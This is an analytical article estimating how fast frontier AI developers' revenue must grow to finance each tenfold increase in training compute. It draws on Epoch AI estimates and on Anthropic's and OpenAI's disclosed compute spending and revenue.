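# The Revenue Growth Needed to Finance Each Tenfold Increase in AI Training Compute

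## Training compute and the companies that pay for it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. Researchers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations, i.e. single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). They usually write the totals in powers of ten, so 2e25 FLOP means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Developers of the largest models have multiplied their training compute four- or fivefold each year, and each further tenfold increase (one order of magnitude) costs several times as much as the last. A few companies pay for this, partly with money from customers and partly with money from shareholders and lenders who expect customers to pay far more in later years. It is unclear whether these two sources can also fund the next tenfold increase.

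The research organization Epoch AI maintains a database of AI models with estimates of their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, was trained with 3e23 FLOP, GPT-4 (March 2023) with about 2e25, and Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) with about 5e25. The first model above 1e26 FLOP in the database was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is roughly 5e26 FLOP, for Grok-3's successor, Grok 4.

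The growth rate depends somewhat on which models are counted. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1x a year for all notable models since 2010, about 4.2x since 2018 for models that ranked in the top ten by compute when released, and about 5x for the largest language models since mid-2020. It recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary and tested that range by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4x a year would have reached 1e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release, and 5x would have reached 3e25. The estimated compute for GPT-4 lies between the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. A tenfold increase takes about 17 months at 5x a year and about 20 months at 4x.

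Recent growth is harder to measure. The largest known training run grew 25-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, released in July 2025, or about 4x a year. But the Grok 4 figure rests on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch also has little data on closed models released since early 2025, and newer runs may well be larger. Developers have increased training compute by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller part to better chips.

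### Final runs, research and inference

The FLOP figures above refer to the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) uses a great deal of compute to run smaller experiments, generate synthetic data, test which ideas deserve a full run, and train models that it never releases. R&D compute includes all of this work and the final run. The rest of a developer's compute goes to inference (running a trained model to answer requests), which brings in the revenue.

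Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs of released models. They found shares of 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. These are also shares of spending, and the final run's share of the operations performed is probably higher, because chips tend to be idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Even with these limits, the figures suggest that using the cost of the final run as the cost of developing a model understates it by a factor of between four and ten.

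Developers divide their compute differently between R&D and inference. OpenAI split its compute about equally between the two in 2025, after R&D had the larger share the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still devotes most of its compute to R&D. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and has had more customer demand than it could serve, so a larger training run costs it both the compute bill and the sales it could have made with the same chips.

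### Where a customer's dollar goes

Much of what outsiders know about this money comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. According to figures that Tom's Hardware derived from the filing, for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on compute to serve paying customers, at most 4 cents on compute for free users of Claude, and at least 36 cents on compute for training, research and internal use. Compute took 55 cents in total. Marketing and the fees of partners who resell Claude took up to another 19 cents. Salaries and other costs brought total spending to about $1.04, leaving an operating loss of about 4 cents.

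The 55 cents go to fees for cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, rent for data-center space, equipment leases and energy bills, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Most of the recipients are either hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

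The cloud company has already spent much more than its share by the time it receives it. It has bought chips from Nvidia or ordered chips of its own design (Google's are called TPUs, Amazon's Trainium), and has built a data center or leased one from a specialist owner. A data center that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, so more than half of the money goes to the companies that make chips and the machines around them.

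Few owners have $38 billion in cash, so most use profits from other businesses, sell shares, or borrow from banks, bond investors and private funds. Part of what customers pay therefore goes to lenders as interest and repayments, and whatever remains at each stage belongs to that company's shareholders.

Shareholders and lenders put up the money first. The data center then takes about two years to build, and the developer signs contracts for capacity (Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead). Subscribers pay last, so everyone else has to commit money without knowing how many subscribers there will be.

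Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Some of what Anthropic pays Amazon for chips may therefore be money that Amazon invested.

### Renters and owners

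OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own enormous amounts of hardware, and their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, use part of it. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
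|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Part of Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Part of Meta's own fleet, plus some rented capacity |
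| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centers in Memphis |

The OpenAI estimate has the firmest basis, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs older products such as recommendation systems. The companies also don't divide neatly into renters and owners. Meta began to rent large amounts of capacity in late 2025, and SpaceXAI now rents out some of its own, including to Anthropic.

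Google and Meta can pay for a training run out of advertising profits, whether or not the resulting model earns anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they must rent computing power with money from customers or investors. If they cannot pay, part of the loss falls on the cloud companies, which have bought the chips and still owe whatever they borrowed to buy them.

### Capital expenditure, amortized cost, run rate and booked revenue

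Reports on AI spending use two measures of cost and two of revenue, often without saying which.

The cost of an AI training project can correctly be reported as either capital expenditure or amortized cost. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. Amortized cost is the share of an asset's price charged to the period, or the training run, that uses it. For example, a hypothetical company pays $12 billion in January for a cluster of chips it expects to use for four years. Its capital expenditure is $12 billion in the first year and nothing in the next three, while its amortized cost is $3 billion in each of the four years. A training run that occupies the whole cluster for two months costs $500 million in chips, plus electricity and staff.

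Epoch AI used two methods to estimate that Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million. One multiplied 246 million chip-hours by the market rent of about $2 an hour. The other added the power bill to the chips' amortized cost, which is the portion of their value that the run used up. The two results agree, as they should if rents roughly cover what the chips cost their owners, but both depend on the same uncertain number of chip-hours. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also uses amortized cost and includes the cost of staff.

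A developer that rents its chips has little capital expenditure of its own. It records the rent as a running cost, and the cloud company records the capital expenditure, so adding the two together counts the same chips twice.

Booked revenue is what a company has earned over a period that has ended. A run rate is recent revenue, often the latest month's, scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $100 million in January, $200 million in February and so on, up to $1.2 billion in December, books $7.8 billion for the year. Its run rate in December is twelve times $1.2 billion, or $14.4 billion. The two figures are equal when sales are constant, and the gap between them widens the faster sales grow.

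Anthropic's run rate and booked revenue differ widely. Its run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The company booked $4.7 billion that quarter, slightly more than the $4.6 billion it booked in all of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. A run rate is useful for a company that changes this quickly, because last year's accounts describe a much smaller business. But it assumes that revenue will stay at the latest month's level for the next eleven months.

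Mixing these measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If the two invented companies were one, comparing its $12 billion of capital expenditure with its $7.8 billion of booked revenue would suggest a large loss, while comparing its $3 billion of amortized cost with its $14.4 billion revenue run rate would suggest a large profit. The business covers its costs if a year's booked revenue is at least as large as that year's amortized cost or rent plus its other expenses. Comparing capital expenditure with the cash a company has or can raise shows whether it can start building.

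### Revenue and belief in revenue

Epoch AI previously analyzed how far training could grow if money were no obstacle. It considered power, chip manufacturing, data and signal delays within very large clusters, and concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, or about 2.6 orders of magnitude more. Epoch thought that whether developers would attempt such a run depended on their willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but it largely left that question aside. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) addresses it. The largest developers now plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits and possibly beyond what they can raise by themselves.

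Revenue covers part of the cost of training compute, and investors who expect future revenue to repay them cover the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion in annualized revenue by August 2026, by Epoch AI's count. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments, according to its prospectus, as cited in Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. It had booked only about $21 billion in revenue since the start of 2023 and had spent more than that on running the business, so the $132 billion must have come almost entirely from investors. Many of them lent the money as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. These investors will want a return, and Anthropic has signed compute contracts so large that, in Understanding AI's assessment, its annual revenue has to reach hundreds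 of billions of dollars to recoup their cost.

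## What each tenfold increase in training compute costs

A tenfold increase in training compute costs less than ten times as much, because chips improve while developers scale up. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, has historically grown about 30% a year.

How much this saves depends on how long the increase takes. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of G each year and price-performance by a factor of p. A tenfold increase then takes

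T = ln 10 / ln G years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Over that time the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of p^T, so the larger run costs

10 / p^T

times as much as the smaller one. With G = 4.5, the middle of the range for recent growth, T is about 1.5 years. With p = 1.3, a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute at the end of that period as at the start, and the cost rises by a factor of 10 / 1.49, or about 6.7.

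The cost multiplier depends only slightly on G. It is 6.5 if compute grows 4x a year and 6.9 if it grows 5x, because faster growth leaves less time for chips to improve. How fast price-performance improves makes a larger difference, as the table shows for G = 4.5.

| Yearly growth in compute per dollar | Cost of a tenfold increase | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times | No improvement at all |
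| 6% | 9.1 times | Chips sold from early 2023 to mid-2024 |
| 30% | 6.7 times | Epoch AI's rough historical average |
| 40% | 6.0 times | A somewhat faster rate, for comparison |
| 49% | 5.4 times | Chips sold from 2023 to 2025, on average |

### The record since 2016

Past costs grew more slowly than this formula suggests. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, estimates the amortized cost of hardware and energy for 41 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. That cost grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5x a year. Training compute for top-ten models grew about 4.2x a year over roughly the same period, so each tenfold increase in compute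 raised the cost only about fourfold.

One likely reason is that developers switched to less precise number formats, in which a chip performs more operations per second, and they can't repeat most of that gain. The other is that the researchers had to guess what Google's own chips cost to produce. Excluding models trained on those chips, costs grew about 3x a year, and the cost multiplier for a tenfold increase in compute rises to nearly six.

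More recent evidence also suggests that training cost rises about sixfold for each tenfold increase in compute. The paper put GPT-4's final run at $40 million, and Epoch AI later estimated Grok 4's cost at $490 million. Cost therefore rose about 12-fold while compute rose 25-fold, which is a factor of six per tenfold increase. Both costs are rough estimates, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But Epoch AI also reports that training costs are rising 3.5x a year while compute rises 5x, which gives the same factor.

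The researchers extended the 2.4x trend from GPT-4 and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The same trend would have put the largest run of mid-2025 at about $310 million, and Grok 4 cost somewhat more than that.

### Why price-performance can stall

Price-performance improves mostly when a new generation of chips reaches buyers. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Compute per dollar grew an average of 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. The slow period lasted about 18 months, which is how long training compute takes to grow tenfold at 4.5x a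 year.

The 49% average probably overstates what a developer that rents its chips has gained. It is based on peak speeds from specification sheets, and its prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are what those companies pay their manufacturers, which excludes the margin they charge cloud customers. A 30% average is the safer assumption for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even 30% looks optimistic for 2026. Epoch AI noted in May that hourly rents for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and chips available without a contract were sold out. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, and the H100 dates from 2022. If rents rose 30% a year for the full 18 months, with no offsetting gains from better chips, a tenfold increase in compute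 would cost about 15 times as much.

That is an extreme case. Shortages encourage suppliers to expand, and a developer that signed a fixed-price contract before the increase keeps its old price. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the shortage. The formula treats G and p as independent, though they may not be. When the largest buyers quadruple their compute in a year, they can drive up its price.

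Memory is another weak point. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their AI chips and found that memory's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. This is partly because newer chips carry more memory. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, against 141 for the older H200. The extra memory makes the chips more useful, so the rising share doesn't mean that price-performance is falling, but it does make a chip's cost depend heavily on memory prices. At a share of 63%, a one-third rise in those prices adds about 21% to the cost of a chip's components. Nvidia's margins are large enough that it could absorb such an increase.

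### From multiples to dollars

Current frontier training runs cost about $500 million in compute alone, and the next generation will need $1 billion to $10 billion, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. The $500 million figure agrees with the estimate for Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025. If compute grows 4.5x a year from that point and price-performance improves 30% a year, a run of 5e27 FLOP would cost about $3.3 billion and arrive in early 2027. The next tenfold increase, to 5e28 FLOP, would cost about $22 billion and arrive in the second half of 2028.

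A training run of 2e29 FLOP, which Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, is 400 times the size of Grok 4's. At 2025 prices it would cost $200 billion. If compute per dollar improves 30% a year, the price of compute will fall by a factor of 1.3^5, or 3.7, in five years, and the same run would cost about $54 billion in mid-2030. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, runs will reach this size about a year earlier, when one would cost about $70 billion. Waiting the extra year would save a developer about $16 billion.

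The 2030 estimate depends heavily on how fast price-performance improves, because an error in the assumed annual rate compounds over five years. The cost would be $37 billion if price-performance improved by 40% a year, $27 billion at 49%, and $200 billion if it didn't improve at all.

### The cluster for a 2030 run

Buying the chips for this run would cost several times the $54 billion charged for their use. For GPT-4, an early example, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, compared with an amortized cost of $40 million for the run.

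Training Grok 4 took about 246 million chip-hours, so a 2030 run 400 times larger would take 98 billion hours on chips as fast as an H100. If it lasted about 120 days, near the middle of the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, it would require a cluster equivalent to 34 million H100s.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data centers held about 0.92 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). If that rate continued for four more years, each gigawatt would hold 3.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The cluster would need just under 10 gigawatts, about five times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's May 2026 figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, building the cluster would cost about $370 billion.

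This is a rough number. The cluster would cost about $490 billion if the run had to finish in 90 days, and about $270 billion if it could take 165. The calculation also assumes that the price of a gigawatt stays constant while computing power per gigawatt grows 40% a year, which is more optimistic than the 30% used for the run. At 30%, the cluster would cost about $500 billion.

The cost also depends on whether capacity is measured by the power of the servers alone or of the whole facility. In Epoch AI's model, $38 billion buys a data center with one gigawatt of Nvidia GB200 servers, and cooling and other overheads draw additional power. Epoch AI had earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. If OpenAI's disclosed capacity refers to whole facilities, the lower price applies, and the 120-day cluster would cost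 about $290 billion.

In Epoch AI's model, the full yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center is about $8.5 billion, including the return that investors require. On that basis, 120 days of the 2030 cluster would cost its owner about $27 billion, half of the $54 billion derived from market rents. This gap is plausible because rents include the cloud company's profit, and using cloud prices also doubled the cost estimates for earlier models. The owner's cost depends on how long the chips stay useful. A gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

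### The rest of the R&D bill

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

The total came from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research spending $2 billion in 2024 and total R&D spending, including training, $5 billion. The figures are unaudited and include projections for the last quarter of the year.

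For the final runs, Epoch AI counted models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025, because models usually come out some months after training. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. With 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $375 million, most of the $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to all final runs. The 10% share depends little on the accounting method. If OpenAI had spread its research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8%.

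Denain and Wu had better data on total spending for MiniMax and Z.ai, whose listing documents report R&D compute of $141 million and $216 million over roughly a year. They had to estimate the cost of the final training runs. They converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours, assuming that chips ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed for most of the training, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3. They then combined the uncertainties in a simulation with 50,000 draws. MiniMax's final runs made up an estimated 23% of its R&D compute spending, but this share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's documents cover only compute bought from other companies, so its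 true share may be below 12%.

Smaller developers can copy what the leaders have already found to work, so one might expect them to put more of their money into final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* assumed a much smaller gap, with total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. That range was based on older models, such as GPT-3, and covered the work on a single model. The later estimates are a better guide to what a developer has to finance because they cover all of a company's R&D compute for a year.

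A company's R&D compute spending can rise even when its final training run uses less compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Staff costs come on top of compute. For the four models that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* examined in detail, including GPT-4, salaries and shares for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, and energy only 2% to 6%. Staff costs may explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put GPT-4's training cost at "more than" $100 million (Fortune, 2024), when the final run is estimated to have cost $40 million. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. That was about 20 times the cost of the largest known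 final run, but not far from OpenAI's whole R&D compute budget in 2025.

If final training runs still account for 10% of R&D compute spending, a $3.3 billion run in early 2027 would imply an R&D compute budget of about $33 billion. Anthropic is already close to that. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. If at least 66% of that still went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, Anthropic was spending at least about $26 billion a year on them.

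For the $54 billion run in 2030, the same share would imply $540 billion of R&D compute. It is hard to know whether the ratio would hold at that size. A developer that rented the 2030 cluster for a full year, and used it for experiments whenever the final run wasn't occupying it, would pay about $164 billion, and the final run would account for a third of that. Reducing the share to 10% would take more than three such clusters running all year. Experiments may not have to grow as fast as the final run, in which case the bill would be closer to $164 billion, though still at least three times the cost of the run.

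## The revenue needed to pay for each tenfold increase

A frontier developer pays for compute with the revenue that remains after its other expenses, plus money from investors and lenders. If it completes one final training run a year, its compute budget for the year is

K/m = cR + X.

K is the cost of the final run, and m is that run's share of all the developer's compute spending, including inference. Dividing K by m therefore gives the whole compute bill. R is the year's booked revenue, c is the share of revenue that can go to compute, and X is the outside capital that the developer spends on compute that year. Solving for revenue gives

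R = (K/m - X) / c.

### Values for the four terms

The trend in training costs puts K at about $3.3 billion for a run of 5e27 FLOP in early 2027 and about $22 billion for a run ten times larger in 2028.

Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up 10% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, excluding inference. Including that year's $1.8 billion of inference lowers the share m to about 7%. Anthropic's share may be similar. In the first half of 2026, 66% of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use. If a tenth of that went to final runs, m was again about 7%. That tenth is OpenAI's 2024 ratio, though, and Anthropic's could be quite different.

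Anthropic's accounts give a firmer value for c. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of those expenses, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Puts SpaceX In Spotlight*. The other $7.6 billion came to 45 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving 55 cents for compute, or a c of 0.55.

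The expenses behind that value include pay in shares and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding both, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%. Compute cost 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, so the remaining costs were 27 cents and c was 0.73. This higher value is closer to the cash Anthropic had available for compute, but giving shares to staff still reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

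X was small for Anthropic that quarter. Its compute bill exceeded 55% of its revenue by $567 million, which equals its reported operating loss.

The table starts from a base case for the early-2027 run and changes one term at a time.

| Case | Required yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Base case: K = $3.3 billion, m = 7%, c = 0.55, X = 0 | $86 billion |
| Final run takes 5% of compute spending | $120 billion |
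| Final run takes 14% of compute spending | $43 billion |
| 73% of revenue can go to compute | $65 billion |
| Investors and lenders supply $10 billion | $68 billion |
| Final run costs $22 billion | $570 billion |
| Final run costs $54 billion (2e29 FLOP in 2030) | $1.4 trillion |

Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. A year of sales at that level would almost pay for the base case without outside capital. The next tenfold increase would require about seven times as much revenue.

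The least certain number in the table is m. In the year of the 2030 run, a developer might need no more than $164 billion of R&D compute, the cost of renting one large enough cluster for twelve months. If R&D still made up 66% of its compute spending, m would be 22%, and the required revenue would fall from $1.4 trillion to about $450 billion. The same amount of outside capital makes less difference at that scale. At a c of 0.55, each additional $1 billion from investors replaces $1.8 billion of revenue, so an extra $10 billion lowers the required revenue by a fifth in the base case but by only about 1% for the 2030 run.

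### How fast revenue has to grow

Suppose that m and c stay constant and that outside capital grows in line with revenue. Compute spending then grows as fast as revenue does. If revenue grows by a factor of g each year and price-performance by a factor of p, the developer's compute grows by a factor of g × p, and a tenfold increase takes

T = ln 10 / ln(g × p) years.

With price-performance improving 30% a year (p = 1.3), this gives:

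| Yearly revenue growth (g) | Yearly compute growth | Years per tenfold increase | Revenue at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5.2 times | 1.4 | 6.9 times |
| 3 times | 3.9 times | 1.7 | 6.4 times |
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 2.4 | 5.3 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 4.4 | 3.2 times |
| None | 1.3 times | 8.8 | The same |

For training compute to keep growing 4.5 times a year, spending has to grow by a factor of 4.5/1.3, or about 3.5, each year. Compute growth of four to five times a year requires spending growth of 3.1 to 3.8 times. A developer whose revenue triples each year falls slightly behind the trend unless it raises more outside capital or spends a larger share of its money on training.

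Slower revenue growth delays each tenfold increase in compute only modestly at first. A drop from fourfold to threefold annual growth adds about four months, while a drop from twofold to 1.3-fold adds two years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that mature technology giants have recently grown 20% to 30% a year. A developer growing at the upper end of that range would need more than four years for each tenfold increase, about three times as long as at present. If its revenue stopped growing, better chips would still give it ten times the compute in just under nine years.

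All these times depend on p. If compute prices stopped falling (p = 1), a developer with tripling revenue would need 2.1 years instead of 1.7. If rents rose 30% a year, as they did in early 2026, it would need 2.8 years.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute

Anthropic's compute spending is roughly quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is roughly tripling, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026). Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized figure of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Measured from the middle of each period, that increase took 3.1 years, so spending grew by a factor of slightly more than 4 per year.

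The rate for OpenAI agrees with two other figures. The company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, and the electrical capacity of its data centers tripled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's figures also provide a rough test of the growth formula. If spending triples each year and price-performance grows by a factor of 1.3, compute should grow by a factor of 3.9. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, based on its electrical capacity and the chips it was likely to be using.

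The two companies differ much more in how their compute spending compares with their revenue.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Revenue | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.51 |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $7.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.59 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |
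| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.58 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | $13 billion (August run rate) | About $1.30 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $50 billion (planned) | Over $40 billion (August run rate) | About $1.20 |

The quarterly ratios up to mid-2026 come from Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, and the 2025 totals from Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith*. Anthropic's ratio fell by four-fifths in five quarters. The company credits better models, which it says made its technology faster and more efficient to develop and serve. Revenue also grew faster than Anthropic could obtain chips.

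Short-term compute purchases help explain why the ratio rose again in the third quarter. Demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked in advance, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic says in its filing that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Even so, the third-quarter ratio wasn't unusual for the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and a rise in compute expenses of $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a compute bill of $18.8 billion, or 56% of revenue.

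The ratio could easily rise further. At full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, its agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is almost as much as Anthropic's entire annualized compute bill in the third quarter, though that bill already included some SpaceX capacity. Anthropic can leave these agreements with 90 days' notice once their minimum terms expire in early 2027.

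The OpenAI ratios are less precise because they compare a full year's spending with one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI will book $40 billion in 2026 only if its average month matches August. The two companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently. OpenAI books only the cut it receives, while Anthropic books the full price the customer pays, as You and Bye point out. The difference matters because almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Subtracting all of the 19% of revenue that Anthropic spent on marketing, sales and partners' fees, which overcorrects, would raise its third-quarter ratio from $0.58 to about $0.72, still considerably lower than OpenAI's.

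### The next two tenfold increases

Anthropic's annualized third-quarter figures are nearly $40 billion in compute spending and about $68 billion in revenue. At recent growth rates, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies its cost by about 6.7. If Anthropic kept the same ratio of spending to revenue, one tenfold increase would raise its yearly compute spending to about $270 billion and require about $455 billion in yearly revenue. A second would raise spending to $1.8 trillion and the required revenue to $3 trillion.

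If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, Anthropic would reach the first of these levels in early 2028 and the second in the autumn of 2029. The first would put it among the world's largest companies, which have annual revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars, and no company has ever come close to the second.

The same calculation for OpenAI gives a less demanding revenue target but a much larger bill for investors. One tenfold increase would raise its compute spending from $50 billion in 2026 to about $335 billion a year. At OpenAI's current ratio of compute spending to revenue, that would correspond to revenue of only about $270 billion. If OpenAI could also put 55% of its revenue into compute, its current $40 billion in revenue would cover $22 billion of the 2026 bill, and outside capital would have to cover the other $28 billion. After one tenfold increase, that gap would be almost $190 billion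 a year. To pay the whole $335 billion from the same 55% share, OpenAI would need about $610 billion in revenue.

A low revenue requirement can therefore result from dependence on investors as well as from efficiency. At Anthropic's 2025 ratio of revenue to compute spending, $270 billion of compute would require $170 billion of revenue.

### When the shares change

These projections hold several shares constant, although those shares have recently changed a lot. Across the industry, AI revenue has grown faster than investment spending, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. If that continued, outside capital would have to cover a shrinking share of the cost.

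The training share can also fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's total compute spending grew by a factor of about 2.5, from $6.8 billion to about $17 billion, but its R&D compute spending grew by a factor of only 1.8, from $5 billion to about $9 billion, because inference took a larger share. A calculation that used only total spending would therefore have overestimated the growth of OpenAI's training budget. At p = 1.3, a tenfold increase takes two years if spending grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and 2.7 years if it grows by a factor of 1.8.

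Developers have a reason to resist this shift. Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, argues that a company that spends most of its compute on inference is treating further training as a poor investment, which would make its business much like a cloud provider's. Developers would rather use today's revenue to persuade investors to fund larger models. They can also put a larger share of their R&D compute into the final run. Doubling that share doubles the size of the run at no extra cost, but a developer can do this only a few times before no compute is left for experiments.

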